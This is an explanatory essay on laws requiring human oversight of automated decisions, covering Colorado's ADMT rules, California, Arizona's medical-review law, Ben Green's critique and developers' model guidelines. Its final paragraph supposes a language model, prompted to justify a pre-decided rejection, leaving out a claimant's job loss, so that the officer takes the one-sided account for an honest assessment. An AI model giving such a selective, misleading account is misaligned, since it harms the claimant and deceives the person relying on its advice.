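California's rules cover employers who use automated decisionmaking technology for employment decisions without meaningful human involvement, according to Littler Mendelson's *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations On Automated Decisionmaking Create New Compliance Challenges* (2025). Employers whose reviewers are meaningfully involved are exempt. Colorado has no such general exemption. Its law can apply even if a person reviews every output before the decision, according to Bryan Cave Leighton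 Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different".

#### Colorado's presumption

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to technology that a company uses to "materially influence" an important decision about a person, such as whether to hire them or lend to them. The state's lawyers then had to work out how to tell whether a score had influenced a manager who denies it.

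In August 2026, Colorado considered two standards for when a system's output counts as influencing a decision. Under the stricter one, described in National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026), influence was presumed if the decision-maker reviewed the output and the outcome was consistent with it. An employer could rebut this by showing that the decision-maker had recorded a judgement before seeing the output, which would have given employers a legal reason to adopt commit-first review. According to Byte Back (2026), many current uses could more easily fall outside the law under the other standard. In October, the state settled on a single standard, which National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026) describes as closer to California's but with a presumption that companies can rebut.

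The state adopted its rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the main provisions. The rules presume that a system influenced a decision when it produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision. To rebut this, the employer needs evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed "substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT stands for automated decision-making technology) and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence.

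The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. They presume that the score influenced her because she saw it, but she can probably rebut that presumption with evidence of her review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut it.

The experiments support the presumption. In the MIT Solve trial, for instance, screeners agreed with GPT-4 much more often when they had seen its recommendation. The list of evidence also fits the research fairly well. It calls for information beyond the output. Payslips, work samples and interviews would count, but reading the software's rationale probably wouldn't, since it is arguably part of the output.

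Overrides are more doubtful as evidence, because careful managers with accurate software may rarely need to override it. If companies start to collect overrides as legal protection, they may encourage harmful ones, like those of most bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study.

A successful rebuttal also exempts that use of the tool from the law, so the applicant loses the law's notices, explanation and right to review. This is reasonable if the manager's own review protected the applicant. But the evidence she needs is about how she worked, and a manager with plenty of time and expertise can still accept a wrong score.

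Businesses objected for other reasons. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado to narrow the presumption to match the statute and complained that the state had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. Those costs could be considerable, because a manager who ignored a score still needs records to prove it.

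Some software falls outside the law because it gives no verdict. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner lists tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for a person to review. A tool that found the relevant passages in a file, the kind of help that worked best in Jain and colleagues' first experiment, might qualify. But software can also steer a decision by leaving things out, and the adopted rules cover output that filters or narrows what the decision-maker considers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026). If an AI ranks several hundred applicants and the manager mainly interviews those at the top, explaining the top applicants' scores will not help her notice a good candidate near the bottom.

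#### After a rejection

Once the law applies, the company has 30 days to tell a rejected person what role the tool played. Under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a company couldn't simply say that the person failed its internal standards. If it had charged a tenant a double deposit because of a risk score, it would have to give the score, such as 82 out of 100, and say that it was based on the tenant's rental history and credit score. The draft also said that developers should include instructions, where appropriate, for working out the main factors behind an individual output.

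The rejected person can also ask for a human review. According to Staney, the company has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 to finish, and AI "may not assist" in the review. This separates advice from decision much more cleanly than asking an officer to both confirm a recommendation and think independently, though the new reviewer may still know the original outcome. The company can refuse if a review wouldn't be commercially reasonable, for example because of its cost or a shortage of qualified staff. The company must then support its refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

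The enforcement date for these rules is uncertain. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the AI company xAI has challenged it. A court order prevents the attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

#### Arizona's medical directors

Under Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026, a health insurer's medical director must individually review a claim before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary, regardless of how much software influenced the decision. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Insurers can still let software approve claims, so the law requires a doctor's review where a mistake would hurt the patient.

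The effect of the Arizona law depends on what "review" means in practice. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. The Arizona law sets no minimum review time and doesn't specify what evidence the doctor must see, so a regulator would have to use other records to show that a doctor hadn't used her own judgment.

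### Whether oversight rules do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules like these can do more harm than good. He surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches: restricting decisions that software makes alone, stressing that officials have discretion, and requiring their involvement to be meaningful. All three assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green reviews evidence that people mostly can't, and that explanations and training don't reliably change this.

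His second argument is political. A city that wants to use a risk tool with known faults can answer critics by pointing out that a judge makes the final decision. The judge's presence makes the tool acceptable without making it accurate, and if something goes wrong, the city and the vendor can blame her. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls the judge's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the person takes the blame despite having little control over the system.

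Green would move the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public, or its representatives, would then have to approve the plan. For the benefits office, the evidence could come from a trial that measures how many right and wrong recommendations its own officers accept. Colorado also puts a burden on the organisation, but only to show that someone reviewed the case properly, not that such reviews catch mistakes.

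I think Green's proposal is stronger than his claim about human ability. Workers at the Allegheny County hotline resisted many wrong scores, and the child-protection workers in Grimon and Mills's trial got better results with an algorithm than without it. Both cases are evidence against a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Neither case weakens his proposal to ask for evidence, because agencies like these could have met his standard by running a pilot.

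The standard could be too demanding if it applied only to algorithms. The officers' unaided decisions may be slow, inconsistent or biased, and the office could hire them without proof that they weren't. A fair standard would compare the proposed arrangement with the present one. It would also have to allow small trials, because an agency can't measure how its staff respond to a tool they have never used.

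#### Reasons for review other than accuracy

Human review can serve purposes besides catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list several roles a person might have, including justifying a decision, protecting the dignity of those it affects, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. A reviewer could fill some of these roles well without improving accuracy.

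Appeal is the most practical example. A claimant has a strong reason to look for mistakes and can bring evidence that neither the software nor the officer had, such as a letter showing that he lost his job last week. But appeals help only the people who make them, and nobody appeals against a wrong approval. Suppose the office wrongly rejects 100 claims, one in five of those claimants appeals, and three-quarters of them succeed. Appeals would correct 15 mistakes, while an officer who caught 30% of the wrong rejections beforehand would prevent 30.

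The argument from dignity is that someone who may lose his home should be able to put his case to a person who understands what losing a home means. This argument has force even if that person is no more accurate than the software, but only if she can change the result. Meeting someone who can't, like the German bank's loan consultants, is hardly more respectful than getting an automated letter.

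The public should be able to hold someone responsible for a wrong rejection, but the officer is a poor choice if she had two minutes to review the application and no access to the payslips. Blaming her could make the decisions worse by giving her another reason to follow recommendations she doubts. The official who chose the software and set the workload may be a better choice.

These purposes can justify keeping a human reviewer even when trials show no gain in accuracy, but they can't justify telling the public that the reviewer is there to catch the software's mistakes. An office that keeps reviewers for these purposes should check whether claimants get a real hearing and whether reviewers can change the outcome, just as an office that keeps them to improve accuracy should count the errors they catch.

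### What developers ask of models that advise

Laws put duties on the organisations that make and use AI. Developers also write rules for how their models should behave, and these rules affect what the officer reads when the advice comes from a language model. The best-known are OpenAI's Model Spec, which it revises often, and the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. Both describe what the developer wants, so they aren't evidence of what the models do.

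The Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution largely agree on uncertainty. Under the December 2025 Model Spec, the model should express uncertainty when this should affect what the user does, especially if a mistake could cause serious harm. The spec ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. Anthropic asks Claude in its constitution to be well calibrated. Good calibration, if models achieved it, could help reviewers more than longer explanations would, as Bansal and colleagues' results with confidence scores suggest.

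Both documents also protect the user's judgement. The Model Spec says that the assistant should have no agenda and should present evidence objectively. If it thinks the user is making a mistake, it can say so, but it should leave the decision to the user. Under the constitution, Claude may influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and should encourage independent thinking. The constitution accepts that people will rely on AI for things they can't check, as they rely on a doctor or an encyclopedia, but says that their trust should depend on whether the AI deserves it. This is close to asking for discernment, although the constitution gives no way to measure it.

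The constitution and the Model Spec differ more on the reasoning trace. The constitution says that Claude's reasoning before an answer can be exploratory but should reflect the true reasoning behind what it does. The Model Spec treats the chain of thought as hidden from users, though they may see a summary. An officer using an OpenAI model therefore can't count on seeing the steps that led to "reject".

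The benefits office can also defeat the purpose of these rules by how it words its request to the model. Anthropic's constitution applies its honesty standards to sincere statements, so Claude doesn't breach them by arguing a side at a user's request. If the office's software has already decided to reject a claim and then prompts a language model to explain why in 50 words, the model could treat this as a request to argue for rejection and leave out the job loss. The officer, who never sees the instruction, would probably read the result as the model's honest assessment. The office could avoid this by giving the model the file without the decision and asking what decision the file supports, how sure the model is and which facts point the other way.
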